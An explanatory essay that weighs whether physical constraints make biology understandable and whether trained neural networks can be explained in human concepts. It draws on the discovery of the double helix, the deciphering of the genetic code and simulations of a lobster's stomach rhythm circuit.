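# Physical constraints in biology and whether neural networks can be understood in human concepts

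## The argument that physical constraints make biology readable

Every living thing consists of ordinary matter and runs on a limited supply of energy. Biologists can therefore use chemistry and physics to rule out many explanations of how an organism does something, sometimes before anyone runs an experiment. An artificial neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots and image classifiers, is a mathematical object, and the laws of chemistry don't determine how its calculations must be arranged. Some writers conclude that a network may solve a problem by dividing it into parts for which people have no concept. Others reply that networks have limits of their own, which will make them readable in much the way that biology is.

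### What a neural network is

A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. The input might encode the pixels of a photograph or a stretch of text, and the output might give a probability for each possible label or next word. Between the two lie layers of simple units called neurons, which resemble nerve cells only loosely. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the results to a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function σ:

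a = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result, a, is the neuron's activation. A common choice of σ turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. With weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of −4, inputs of 3 and 1 give an activation of 1. If the second input rises to 3, the sum becomes −1, so the activation drops to zero.

The weights and biases are the network's parameters. People choose the architecture, meaning the number of layers and how they connect, but nobody chooses the parameters. The weights start out random. A training program then feeds in examples and scores the network's errors with a formula called the loss, L. For each weight w it computes how the loss would change if w changed, and moves w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

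w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

Here η is the step size. This procedure, called gradient descent, repeats until the loss stops falling or the budget runs out. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write, "Neural networks aren't built; they're grown."

Most language models use an architecture called the transformer, which handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Its attention layers move information between positions in the text. Its multilayer perceptron layers, which contain the neurons, work on each position separately and hold about two thirds of the parameters. Every layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers read. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) examined seven transformers with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters.

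Researchers can inspect all of these numbers, compute the output for any input, rerun the calculation exactly, and change any activation partway through to see what happens. In one sense, every output already has an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it the "straightforward explanation". It lists every multiplication and addition, which amounts to a formal proof that this input gives that output. This explanation is correct but nearly useless, because it doesn't help the reader predict what the network will do with a different input.

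Something shorter has to take its place, and the search for it is called reverse engineering. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps, which it describes as the same for an engine, a piece of software or a network. The researcher breaks the system into simpler parts, forms a hypothesis about what each part does and how the parts interact, and tests the hypothesis. If the test fails, either the hypothesis or the division into parts was wrong.

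The goal is to find a mechanism, a set of parts and activities whose organisation produces a behaviour. A system is legible when people can describe it as parts doing nameable jobs, accurately enough to predict the effects of an intervention. In a neural network, the candidate parts include features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents internally, and a circuit is a subset of components and connections that carries out one task.

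### The argument in steps

The case for expecting biology to be legible, and for doubting that networks will be, runs as follows.

1. An organism consists of known kinds of material that obey known laws. Its parts must fit into a limited space, form from the molecules that cells can make, and run on the energy the organism can obtain.
2. Most of the mechanisms that someone could imagine for a given behaviour break one of these limits, so biologists can discard them in advance.
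3. The candidates that remain use parts biologists already recognise, and experiments can choose among them.
4. Training makes one demand on a network, a low loss within the given architecture. Any setting of the weights that meets this demand will do.
5. Nothing in that demand favours settings whose parts match human concepts. A network may therefore divide a problem in ways for which nobody has a name.

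Computers are physical too, but the same weights run on many different chips and give the same answers apart from rounding. We can therefore learn very little from the electronics about how a network's computation is organised.

The conclusion removes a reason to expect a network's parts to be legible, but it is not evidence that the parts of any actual network are illegible. Step 2 is also an empirical claim about biology, and "most" may be true for only some problems.

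### Three jobs for a constraint

The argument requires that physical constraints limit what can exist, eliminate hypotheses, and supply a shared vocabulary of parts. But a constraint can limit what can exist without eliminating hypotheses or supplying a vocabulary.

Oxygen diffuses at a certain rate, and an animal of a given size needs a certain amount of it, so only some designs for breathing will keep that animal alive. The philosophers Green and Jones (2016), in *Constraint-Based Reasoning for Search and Explanation*, cite this case and stress that constraints open possibilities as well as closing them. For example, a rigid skeleton restricts how a body can bend but also lets it stand upright on land. Ross (2023), in *Causal Constraints in the Life and Social Sciences*, adds that many biological constraints are ordinary causes that sit outside the process they limit and stay relatively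 fixed while it runs. For example, a clot that breaks away from a large vein in the leg lodges in the lung, rather than the liver or the arm, because of where the veins lead.

Limits of this kind hold whether or not anyone knows about them, but a researcher can use one to eliminate hypotheses only by knowing it and being able to apply it to a candidate explanation. Green and Jones separate natural constraints, which act on the organism, from formal constraints, which researchers impose on their models, often to approximate the natural ones. They describe how Eldar and colleagues studied BMP, a signalling protein whose concentration varies across the fruit fly embryo and helps to set its pattern. Earlier experiments had shown that this concentration gradient barely shifts when a mutation changes the dose of the genes involved. Eldar and colleagues simulated more than 66,000 versions of the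 network of interacting proteins, varying nine quantities over four orders of magnitude, and discarded every version in which halving a gene's dose changed the BMP level by more than 10%. That left 198, or about 0.3%. All of these had a sharp gradient related to how the protein complexes diffuse, which suggested that an inhibitor carries BMP from place to place, and later experiments confirmed that it does.

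A second case in Green and Jones is less conclusive. Chen and colleagues compared two accounts of the switch that starts programmed cell death. In the direct account, certain proteins activate the proteins that kill the cell, while in the indirect account they only disable the inhibitors of those killer proteins. Both accounts had some experimental support. Chen and colleagues tried 3,000 random sets of parameter values in a simplified model of each. The direct model reproduced four known features of the switch in 316 sets and the indirect model in 31, so they judged the direct account more plausible. This tenfold difference is a good reason to test the direct account first, but it does not show that the indirect account is false.

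In both cases, the researchers filtered candidates by robustness, the expectation that a biological system keeps working when conditions change, rather than by a law of physics. Chemistry had already limited the candidates, since the researchers assumed they would consist of proteins that bind, diffuse and break down. Someone studying a neural network could use the same filter to reject any proposed explanation that stops holding under disturbances the network survives, but would find it harder to borrow the list of candidates.

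That list depends on a shared vocabulary. The philosopher of biology Darden (2002), in *Strategies for Discovering Mechanisms*, observes that explanations in any field "bottom out" in entities and activities that its researchers accept without further analysis. In molecular biology, the entities are ions, molecules and structures such as the ribosome. The activities are mostly shapes docking, as an enzyme docks with the molecule it acts on, and charges attracting or bonding. Because an activity requires particular properties in the things that perform it, a biologist who knows one stage of a mechanism can often infer something about the stages before or after it. Darden calls inferring later stages forward chaining and inferring earlier ones backward chaining. Biologists can also fill in an abstract outline borrowed from a similar case, or assemble a candidate mechanism from familiar modules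 such as receptors and repressors.

The vocabulary has sometimes been incomplete. In the 1950s, biochemists reasoned that because the strong bonds in proteins take energy to form, a high-energy intermediate must come just before the finished protein. They found the intermediate, but were surprised that it was attached to RNA, which had no role in their standard outline of a chemical reaction. In 1970, the discovery of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA back into DNA, gave biologists more mechanisms to consider. A 1988 proposal used the enzyme to explain how bacteria might direct their own mutations, but it turned out to be wrong. So biologists can fully respect chemistry and still lack some of the parts they need for an explanation, and adding parts can make the search for the right explanation longer.

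The lowest-level parts of a neural network are better known than anything in a cell, since each one multiplies, adds or applies a fixed function. But they are the wrong units for explaining what the network does. A ribosome is a recognisable object with a recognisable job, whereas many single neurons in a network respond to several unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues report similar difficulties with attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) and with whole layers. Researchers therefore have to posit features they cannot observe directly, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare to the way physicists posited subatomic particles.

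### Mathematical limits

Some constraints on organisms don't depend on what the organisms are made of, which weakens the contrast between biology and neural networks. Bacteria swim toward food by tumbling less often when conditions improve. If the concentration of food rises and then stays high, the tumbling rate returns exactly to its old level, so the cell stays sensitive to the next change. Engineers have a general method for producing this behaviour, called integral feedback, and Green and Jones describe how John Doyle's group found it in a model of the bacterium.

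Let u be the input, y₁ the actual output and y₀ the level to which the output should return. The system accumulates its error over time in a quantity x and subtracts x from the input:

y₁ = k(u − x), dx/dt = y₁ − y₀

The system can settle only when x stops changing, which requires y₁ = y₀ whatever the values of u and the gain k. Doyle's group also argued that any system that adapts perfectly without finely tuned parameters must contain integral feedback. A later study found a second wiring pattern that also produces perfect adaptation, but a review has since classed both patterns as forms of integral control, which jet aircraft also use.

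If the necessity claim is right, it would also hold for a trained network that adapted in this way, provided the network met the conditions of the proof. Ross reports a more purely mathematical example from the philosopher Marc Lange, in which a mother cannot divide 23 whole strawberries equally among three children, whatever the physical properties of the fruit. A researcher can use limits like these to decide what to look for in a network before examining its internals. But they fix only the general form of a solution, and many different arrangements of molecules or weights can carry out integral feedback.

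### Do networks have constraints that do the same work?

Gurnee and colleagues compare networks with biology in an appendix and reach the opposite conclusion to that of the five-step argument. They grant that there is no reason for gradient descent to produce representations that people can read, but point out that the same is true of natural selection, and biologists have still made great progress. They attribute this progress to the constraints on organisms, which must economise on energy and space, store their genes in DNA and RNA, and build their working parts from proteins. These constraints produce recurring motifs that people can recognise and reverse-engineer. They think networks are also significantly constrained by the number of parameters, the non-linear functions, the overall size of the weights (the "weight norm", which training often penalises), and the range of algorithms that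 the architecture can express.

These training constraints clearly limit what can exist, and in small networks they can shape a solution closely. It is less clear that they help rule out explanations or identify a network's parts. A limit of several billion parameters excludes few hypotheses about how a model recognises sarcasm, for example, and a cap on the size of the weights doesn't show what the parts are. Limited capacity can even make a network harder to read, because the network can fit more in by packing more features into a layer than the layer has neurons. This arrangement, called superposition, leaves neurons that respond to unrelated things.

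The appendix makes a better argument when it discusses experiments. Researchers can run any intervention they like on a network quickly and easily, and they can observe every internal quantity. Biologists need to rule out hypotheses in advance partly because each experiment takes so much time and money. When testing is this easy, having more hypotheses to test does less harm. Easy testing therefore helps make up for a weaker ability to rule out hypotheses in advance, but it doesn't help if researchers lack the vocabulary to state the right one.

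A similar dispute arose two years earlier around an online essay. In *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability*, Pope (2021) asks the reader to imagine that an alien hands over a set of AI systems built on inhuman principles. Investigators may use only 1960s technology and at most ten electrodes per system, each much larger than the circuits it touches. They cannot pause or copy the systems. Neuroscientists worked under roughly these conditions, yet in 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner found regions of the rat brain where an electric current acts as a reward. Since natural selection did not favour brains for being easy to study, Pope infers that designs that are both capable and readable cannot be rare. Pope also suggests that brains might be easier to read than the networks of the time because neurons in the brain have sparse connections, widespread activity uses energy, and regions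 specialise to some degree.

The brain results do not show that the brain is fully legible. An experimenter who knows that a current in a certain place is rewarding can predict the effect of one intervention, but still knows little about how the region computes anything. Pope defines "interpretable" loosely, counting useful control as well as understanding, and the essay concedes that some of the brain research it cites is probably oversold.

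One reader objected in the comments that brains are a poor guide to neural networks. The reader argued that a brain needs a lot of redundancy to survive blows to the head and parasites that try to control it, and that this redundancy is why even a crude electrode works. According to the reader, brains face many such constraints that machine learning does not, probably too many to list. The reader thought a network under pressure only to perform would resemble the shortest possible program for a task, which no one could follow or modify.

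Pope answered that training often injects random noise into a network, a harsher and more frequent disturbance than a knock on the head. According to the essay, one such technique, dropout, makes networks harder to read. If each neuron has a 10% chance of being switched off, a concept needs three neurons to have a 99.9% chance of getting through. Pope's main reply was that the programming analogy supports the opposite conclusion. Gradient descent changes every part of a network at every step, so if the parts were as entangled as those of the shortest program, each change would break the others and learning would stall. Circuits that learn together must therefore stay readable to one another. As evidence, Pope cited a finding that later layers of transformers reuse a word's input code when they push the output toward that word.

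This reply resembles an older argument about organisms. Herbert Simon held that evolved systems should be nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions within each part are stronger than interactions between parts. Such a system can survive the loss of a part, and evolution can change one part without changing the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) treats this as a reason to expect that biological mechanisms have real divisions that investigators can find. The argument does not depend on chemistry, so it could also apply to neural networks if training rewards modularity, as evolution seems to. Pope's version has a gap, though, because a later layer can "read" an earlier one whenever a weighted sum recovers the relevant information, while people need a description of the signal, which may not exist.

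### Alien concepts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi state the worry more precisely. Let C_M be the set of concepts a machine uses and C_H the set a human interpreter understands. If C_H contains all of C_M, the interpreter already has every concept needed to follow the machine. Otherwise, some of the machine's concepts are in C_M \ C_H. Many of these may become understandable with effort, translation or a good explanation. Those that stay "effectively untranslatable" into human terms are alien concepts, which form a smaller set, C_A, within C_M \ C_H. They threaten interpretability only to the extent that the machine's behaviour depends on them.

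The hope that this dependence is slight is called the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence "within some explanatory complexity class". The weak form replaces "everything" with "most". The idea is modelled on universal computation. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, and perhaps any sufficiently capable mind can understand any other of the same class, given enough time and suitable memory aids. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave the complexity class undefined and say they offer no arguments for the principle, which they present as a conjecture on which the field depends. Neither the principle nor the argument from physical constraints can settle how a particular network works.

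They add the useful condition that an explanation should grow more slowly than the number of parameters, because a description as long as the network would help nobody. Without a limit on length, hardly anything would count as untranslatable. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, accept that any machine concept may be describable in ordinary language, though perhaps only in a long and cumbersome way.

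Unfamiliar concepts therefore come in grades, and evidence for one grade is often mistaken for evidence of another.

- **Unfamiliar but expressible.** Nobody expected the network to use the distinction, but existing terms can state it. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, by a method from Fourier analysis. Researchers understood the method only in retrospect, but the mathematics was already familiar.
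- **Learnable with effort.** No concise description is available, but people can pick up the distinction from examples and practice. Hewitt and colleagues put certain chess concepts from the program AlphaZero here, calling them "alien, but learnable", which is a milder use of "alien" than Ayonrinde and Jaburi's.
- **Untranslatable.** People cannot acquire the distinction even with effort, although they may be able to locate it in the network and measure its effects, a possibility that Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, explore.

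Each grade requires different evidence. To show that a concept is expressible, someone has to write a description of it and check that the description correctly predicts what interventions do. To show that it is learnable, people have to apply it correctly to new cases. Untranslatability is much harder to establish, because a failed translation may only mean that the translators gave up too early or divided the network into the wrong parts.

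## DNA and the genetic code

In 1953, James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA, largely by ruling out arrangements that chemistry does not allow. Over the next eight years, Crick and others tried to deduce how DNA specifies proteins, and every scheme they proposed was wrong. Some of the same people worked on both problems, and both concerned the same molecule, which suggests that the outcomes differed because the problems did.

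### How chemistry narrowed the search for the double helix

A DNA chain is made of units called nucleotides, each with a sugar, a phosphate group and a base. By the early 1950s, chemists knew that sugars and phosphates alternate along the chain to form a backbone, with one base attached to each sugar. They had also identified the four bases. Adenine (A) and guanine (G) are purines, which have two rings of atoms, while thymine (T) and cytosine (C) are pyrimidines, which have one. They did not know how many chains a DNA molecule contains, whether the bases point inward or outward, or how the parts fit together.

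The chemists Linus Pauling and Robert Corey had proposed a model of DNA with three intertwined chains, the phosphates in the middle and the bases on the outside. Watson and Crick (1953), in *Molecular Structure of Nucleic Acids*, gave two reasons for rejecting it. First, they believed that the DNA in the X-ray experiments was a salt, so its phosphates had lost their acidic hydrogens and carried negative charges. These charges would repel each other near the axis, and without the hydrogens it was unclear what would hold the chains together. Second, some atoms in the model seemed to sit closer together than unbonded atoms can. Pauling was a leading chemist and knew these principles, so knowing a constraint did not guarantee applying it correctly.

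With the phosphates on the outside, the repulsion matters much less, and positive ions can easily reach them. The bases must then go inside. This arrangement doesn't determine the number of chains. Another researcher, Fraser, had a three-chain model with the bases inside, and Watson and Crick set it aside only because it was "rather ill-defined".

The dimensions came from X-rays, which scatter from a DNA fibre in a pattern that depends on the distances at which its structure repeats. Watson and Crick's model had two chains running in opposite directions, with a nucleotide on each chain every 3.4 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). They assumed that each nucleotide was turned 36° from the one before, so a full turn took ten nucleotides, or 34 ångströms. In a helix this regular, the gap between the backbones has a constant width, and any bases that fill it must span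 that width.

Four bases can form ten different pairs, ignoring order. Three of these (A–A, G–G and A–G) join two purines and are too wide for the gap between the backbones. Another three (T–T, C–C and T–C) join two pyrimidines and are too narrow. Watson at one point paired each base with another of its own kind, as drawn in the memoir *The Double Helix*, but the backbones would have to bulge at every A–A and pinch at every C–C. Only A–T, A–C, G–T and G–C remain.

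Hydrogen bonding ruled out two more pairings, A with C and G with T. Hydrogen bonds are weak attractions between a hydrogen atom on one molecule and an oxygen or nitrogen atom on another, so they depend on where the hydrogens are. Guanine and thymine can each exist in a keto or an enol form, which differ in the position of a hydrogen atom. Textbooks often drew the enol forms, but the chemist Jerry Donohue told Watson and Crick that the keto forms were much more likely. With the keto forms, the bonding positions match for A with T and for G with C, but not for the other two pairings. The two remaining pairs also have nearly the same width and meet the backbones in the same way, so they can follow one another in any order without distorting the helix.

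Erwin Chargaff and others had already found that DNA contains almost equal amounts of A and T, and almost equal amounts of G and C. The pairing rule requires both equalities, whereas pairing each base with its own kind would explain neither.

Watson and Crick wrote that their model "must be regarded as unproved" until someone had checked it against more exact X-ray results. They said that it rested mainly on published data and on arguments about molecular shape, although according to the US National Library of Medicine they did not fully disclose how much they owed to Rosalind Franklin's X-ray work. Chemistry left only a few candidates, but the argument about widths could not have been made without measurements of the fibre.

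The structure also suggested how cells copy DNA, since the sequence of one chain determines the sequence of the other. Darden uses this inference as an example of forward chaining, or inferring a later stage from an earlier one. The slight charges that hold the pairs together would also let loose bases line up along a single chain. If the helix opened and this happened along both chains, the result would be two identical helices, so explaining copying did not require guessing at a new kind of part.

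### From structure to code

The pairing rule applies only across the helix. Watson and Crick noted that the order of the bases along a single chain did not appear to be restricted. In a second article a few weeks later, *Genetical Implications of the Structure of Deoxyribonucleic Acid* (1953), they proposed that this order carries the genetic information. DNA can store many different messages because chemistry allows any order. For the same reason, the stability of the helix does not reveal what a particular order means.

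DNA mostly specifies proteins, which are chains of smaller molecules called amino acids. Cells use 20 standard kinds of amino acid to build them. To make a protein, a cell first copies the DNA into RNA, a similar molecule with the base uracil (U) in place of T. Two bases can form only 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, too few for 20 amino acids, but three can form 64. The genetic code is the table that shows which triplet of bases, or codon, stands for which amino acid.

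The physicist George Gamow made the first serious attempt at this table in 1954, relying on shape. Roth's *Deciphering the Genetic Code* recounts that Gamow noticed that neighbouring bases in DNA and neighbouring amino acids in a protein are about the same distance apart (0.34 and 0.37 nanometres). He supposed that amino acids fit into diamond-shaped cavities in the DNA, each with four bases at its corners. The left and right corners are always a pair, either A–T or G–C, and the top and bottom corners can hold any two bases. If swapping opposite corners makes no difference, there are two choices for the pair and ten for the other two bases, which gives exactly 20 kinds of cavity.

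It was a physical hypothesis, and known facts ruled it out. Cells build proteins outside the nucleus, away from the DNA. Neighbouring diamonds also share bases, so changing one base would always alter two or three amino acids. But the insulins of sheep and rats were known to differ in just one. Sydney Brenner, a colleague of Crick's, then ruled out all overlapping triplet codes. He counted by hand through the known protein sequences and found that such a code would need 70 triplets, more than the 64 available.

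Meanwhile, in 1955, Crick had suggested that each amino acid is carried to the template by its own adaptor molecule and never fits against the bases itself. He was right, and the adaptors are now called transfer RNA. Three bases on the adaptor, the anticodon, pair with a codon through much the same chemistry as in the double helix. An enzyme attaches the amino acid to another part of the molecule. Because the amino acid and the anticodon are separate, chemistry need not dictate which amino acid goes with which codon.

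### The comma-free code

Crick then worked on how the cell finds where each triplet begins. The sequence ACGGAC could mean ACG followed by GAC, but starting one letter late would give CGG. In *Comma-less Codes*, Crick, Griffith and Orgel (1956) considered two answers. The cell might always start at one end and work along, or the code might use only certain triplets, chosen so that starting in the wrong place would give only nonsense. They had no evidence for or against the first idea, so they developed the second and published it in 1957.

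The argument is short.

1. Four bases form 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 triplets.
2. AAA cannot stand for anything. A protein may contain the same amino acid twice in a row, which would require AAAAAA, and that sequence contains AAA in the wrong positions too. CCC, GGG and UUU fail for the same reason, leaving 60.
3. The 60 fall into groups of three that are rotations of one another, such as AGU, GUA and UAG. If AGU has a meaning, then AGUAGU must be a legal message, and reading it one or two letters late gives GUA or UAG. Both must therefore be nonsense, so each group supplies at most one usable triplet.
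4. There are 60 ÷ 3 = 20 groups, and so at most 20 amino acids.

Crick and colleagues also showed that a code can reach this limit. In one such code, the bases are ordered A, C, G, U, and a triplet is legal only if its middle letter comes later in that order than its first and no earlier than its third. Exactly 20 triplets qualify. A reader who starts one or two letters late never finds a legal triplet. Starting one letter late gives a triplet that begins with the second and third letters of a legal one, so its middle letter never comes later in the order than its first. Starting two letters late gives a triplet that ends with the first two letters of a legal one, so its middle letter comes earlier in the order than its last.

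The match with the 20 amino acids impressed nearly everyone. "20 became the magic number", Brenner told the biologist Bob Goldstein, whose essay *On Francis Crick, the genetic code, and a clever kid* (2018) describes the episode. But other schemes also gave 20. God Plays Dice (2008), a mathematics blog, gives the comma-free limit for an alphabet of n bases as (n³ − n)/3. If only the composition of a triplet mattered and not the order of its letters, the number would be n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. Both formulas give 20 for four bases, but for five they give 40 and 35. Gamow's diamonds had produced 20 by yet another calculation. At most one of these schemes could be right, so getting the right number was not strong evidence for any of them.

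The target of 20 amino acids was also less firm than it seemed. Gamow had started with a list of the 25 most common amino acids and, according to Roth, kept the first 20 because the diamond code had room for no more. Watson and Crick then drew up their own list of 20, which proved correct, though Roth sees no biochemical reason at the time for that number. Crick never fully trusted the comma-free code, and in 1958 he wrote that it might be "complete nonsense" or "the heart of the matter".

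### How experiments settled the table

In 1961, Nirenberg and Matthaei added artificial RNA to an extract of crushed bacteria that could still make protein. The RNA, called poly-U, contained only the base U. They supplied amino acids, varied which one was radioactive between tests, and measured how much radioactivity ended up in protein. For the amino acid phenylalanine, they measured 44 counts per minute per milligram of protein without poly-U and 39,800 with it. RNA made only of A or only of C barely changed the phenylalanine count. Poly-U had little effect on the counts for 17 other amino acids, and the product behaved chemically like a chain of pure phenylalanine. In a note added before publication, they reported that RNA made only of C directs the cell to use proline.

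In a comma-free code, UUU and CCC must be meaningless, so poly-U should have produced no protein. Nirenberg and Matthaei's result contradicted the theory even though they had not yet shown that the code used triplets, because the argument against AAA also rules out words of two, four or five identical bases. It does not rule out one-base words, but there are only four of those, too few to specify 20 amino acids.

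The immediate aim, according to Nirenberg (2004) in *Deciphering the genetic code*, was to find out whether messenger RNA, the RNA copy that directs protein synthesis, existed, not to test the theory. Two other laboratories had tried artificial RNA made only of A and detected no protein. The RNA had produced a chain of the amino acid lysine, but the acid they used to collect proteins did not precipitate it.

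Researchers took until 1966 to fill in the rest of the table. Nirenberg's group and a rival group under Severo Ochoa first used RNA with bases in random order but known proportions, which revealed the composition of many codons but not the order of their bases. Nirenberg and Philip Leder then made single triplets with a known sequence and observed which adaptor, carrying its amino acid, attached to a ribosome, the structure that assembles proteins, in the presence of each triplet.

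The chemist Gobind Khorana instead made RNA with repeating patterns. ChemistryViews gives an example of how this revealed the code. RNA that repeats AC contains two codons, ACA and CAC, and it produced a protein in which threonine and histidine alternated, so each codon could stand for either amino acid. RNA that repeats AAC can be read as all AAC, all ACA or all CAA, depending on where reading begins, and it produced chains of pure asparagine, pure threonine and pure glutamine. ACA is the only codon, and threonine the only amino acid, that appears in both experiments, so ACA stands for threonine and CAC must stand for histidine.

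### Why elegance misled

The comma-free rule was what Green and Jones call a formal constraint, but it matched no real limit on the organism. Cells keep their place more simply, by starting at a particular point and reading three bases at a time. *General Nature of the Genetic Code for Proteins* (Crick, Barnett and colleagues, 1961) reported evidence of this from a virus that infects bacteria. Adding one or two bases to a gene usually destroyed its function, but bringing the total to three with further additions nearby could restore it, because the rest of the gene was again read in the correct groups of three. Crick, Griffith and Orgel had set aside the possibility of a particular starting point in 1956 for lack of evidence.

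The real code also has many redundant words, though the theorists had assumed that a good code would have none. Of the 64 codons, 61 specify amino acids, and most amino acids have between two and six codons. Crick had considered redundant codes in 1955, but kept returning to schemes that gave exactly 20 words. Goldstein adds that Crick had already encountered redundancy in a cipher invented by his ten-year-old son, which used several symbols for each common letter. Crick and a mathematician friend gave up on it after about two days.

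In a 1993 interview for Web of Stories, Crick called the theoretical approach "a salutary lesson" and said it could not have solved the problem. Theory did contribute a sound counting argument against two-base codes and the correct adaptor hypothesis, but neither could show that UUU stands for phenylalanine.

### The frozen accident

*The Origin of the Genetic Code* (Crick, 1968) contrasts two extreme explanations for why each codon specifies the amino acid it does. In the stereochemical theory, each amino acid has a physical affinity for its codon or anticodon, so the code could hardly have been different. In the frozen accident theory, the assignments were largely due to chance and then became impossible to change. A cell that altered the meaning of a codon would alter nearly all its proteins at once, which would almost certainly kill it. Every organism uses nearly the same code because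 all descend from a population that used it.

Crick thought the available evidence made a general stereochemical fit unlikely. In one bacterial strain, an adaptor for the amino acid tyrosine had a mutation that changed its anticodon from GUA to CUA. The adaptor still accepted tyrosine, though Crick wanted more quantitative experiments. If the result is general, the assignments of codons to amino acids depend on the adaptors and their enzymes, and other assignments would be chemically possible.

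Crick regarded only some features of the code as accidental. The code may use four bases because four fit into a double helix and two would have been too few. Its codons may have three letters because two adaptors have to sit side by side on the RNA, and each is about as wide as a double helix. Physical limits may therefore have shaped the format of the code much more than they shaped which amino acid each codon specifies.

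Crick also admitted that the frozen accident theory was "too accommodating", since in a loose way it could explain anything. The stereochemical theory at least made predictions that people could test by measuring how strongly amino acids bind to particular triplets, and Crick urged them to do so.

### Does the code limit errors?

Codons for the same amino acid mostly differ only in their last letter, so many copying or reading errors don't change the amino acid. Similar amino acids also tend to have similar codons. For example, every codon with U in the middle specifies an amino acid that repels water, a property that affects how a protein folds. Changing the first or last letter of such a codon therefore gives either the same amino acid or another that repels water.

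To find out whether this is more than luck, researchers have compared the real code with random alternatives. *Ode to the Code* (Hayes, 2004) reviews the main attempts. In 1991, David Haig and Laurence Hurst generated 10,000 codes that kept the natural groups of codons but shuffled which amino acid belonged to which group. They scored each code by how much a single-letter error would change the amino acid. Only two of the random codes did better than the real one on polar requirement, a measure of attraction to water, but 56% did better on electric charge.

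Hurst and Stephen Freeland later tested a million random codes, and 114 beat the real one on polar requirement. When they accounted for some errors being more common than others, only one did. Critics could still object that polar requirement was the measure that made the code look best. Freeland and Hurst, with Robin Knight and Laura Landweber, therefore inferred how similar amino acids are from the substitutions that actually occur between related proteins, and none of a million random codes beat the real one. This method is partly circular, because the code affects which substitutions occur. They tried to reduce the problem by using only distantly related proteins.

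They concluded that the code was at or near "the best of all possible codes", but the experiments are good evidence only that it is unusually tolerant of errors, at least on these measures. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to assign 20 amino acids to 20 groups of codons, so even if only one in a million is better than the real code, there are more than two trillion better ones.

They also can't show why the code is tolerant of errors. Natural selection may have favoured codes that limited the damage from errors. Crick had proposed another explanation, in which early organisms used only a few amino acids and added more over time. A new amino acid that took over some of an existing one's codons would do the least harm if the two were chemically similar. Many such additions would leave similar amino acids with similar codons, even if codes had never competed on their tolerance of errors.

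The exceptions to the standard code don't decide the matter either. Some protozoa, bacteria and structures inside cells use slightly different tables, so the code is not completely frozen. But Freeland and colleagues found that these variants handle errors no better than the standard code, and sometimes worse, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the code is still improving. An extreme version of Crick's view has fewer defenders now. The Finch and Pea's *Where Does the Genetic Code Come From?* (2015), an interview with the biochemist Charles Carter, rejects the idea of an almost completely arbitrary table as inconsistent with three decades of evidence. However, a code with a strong overall pattern can still leave many individual entries to chance, and nobody could have worked out the table from the pattern alone.

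### What decoding required

The double helix supports the claim that physical constraints make biology understandable, but only for questions where the constraints strongly limit the possible answers. The width of the helix and hydrogen bonding reduced ten possible base pairs to two. Chemistry left 10⁸³ possible genetic codes, by Hayes's count, but researchers still worked out the real one within about five years.

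So a system can be understood even if it contains a largely arbitrary convention. The researchers who deciphered the genetic code had several advantages. They already knew the bases and the amino acids, the table had only 64 entries, and they could give the cell's machinery a message they chose and identify the product. Neural networks are even easier to intervene on, but researchers have no agreed list of their parts.

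## A lobster's stomach rhythm, an evolved chip and a microprocessor

Researchers understand the physics of nerve cells and transistors well enough to write equations for both. This has not made it easy to explain even small circuits, such as one of three nerve cells or a corner of a chip with a few dozen working parts. The reasons differ from case to case.

### Many circuits for one rhythm

A small cluster of nerve cells called the stomatogastric ganglion times the movements of a lobster's stomach muscles. One of its outputs, the pyloric rhythm, repeats about every 1.5 seconds. A pacemaker (a group of electrically coupled cells called AB and PD) fires a burst of pulses, then a cell called LP fires, and then a group called PY. In the standard simplified circuit, every synapse (a junction through which one cell acts on another) is inhibitory, so the pacemaker silences LP and PY while it fires.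 When it stops, they rebound with their own bursts, LP sooner than PY.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely an animal has to set its synapses and cells to produce this rhythm. They simulated a circuit with one model cell for each group and seven synapses. The current I through each synapse followed a standard formula:

I = g s (V − E)

V is the voltage of the receiving cell, and E is the voltage the synapse pulls it toward. The quantity s rises when the sending cell is active and then decays. The strength of the synapse, g, ranged from 0 (no effect) to 100 nanosiemens (enough to hold the receiving cell close to E).

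Each of the three synapses onto PY could have one of six strengths, and each of the other four could have one of five, so there were 6³ × 5⁴ = 135,000 combinations. There were also five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, which makes 150 combinations of cells. Prinz and colleagues simulated all 135,000 × 150 = 20,250,000 circuits, which took several months on a cluster of computers.

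About 4 million of the circuits, or 20%, fired in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then applied a stricter test based on recordings from 99 lobsters. They measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst, and kept only the circuits that fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average on every feature. That left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the original total.

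The remaining circuits still varied widely. They included all 150 combinations of cells, and six of the seven synapses took every strength in the tested range. The seventh, from LP to PY, exceeded 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the circuits, and it is also weak in real animals. Two of the circuits produced almost the same pattern even though all the conductances that Prinz and colleagues compared differed at least threefold. They then narrowed the target further by picking three circuits and looking for others within 10% of each on all 15 features. This gave groups of 534, 633 and 207 circuits, in which most synapses still covered the full range.

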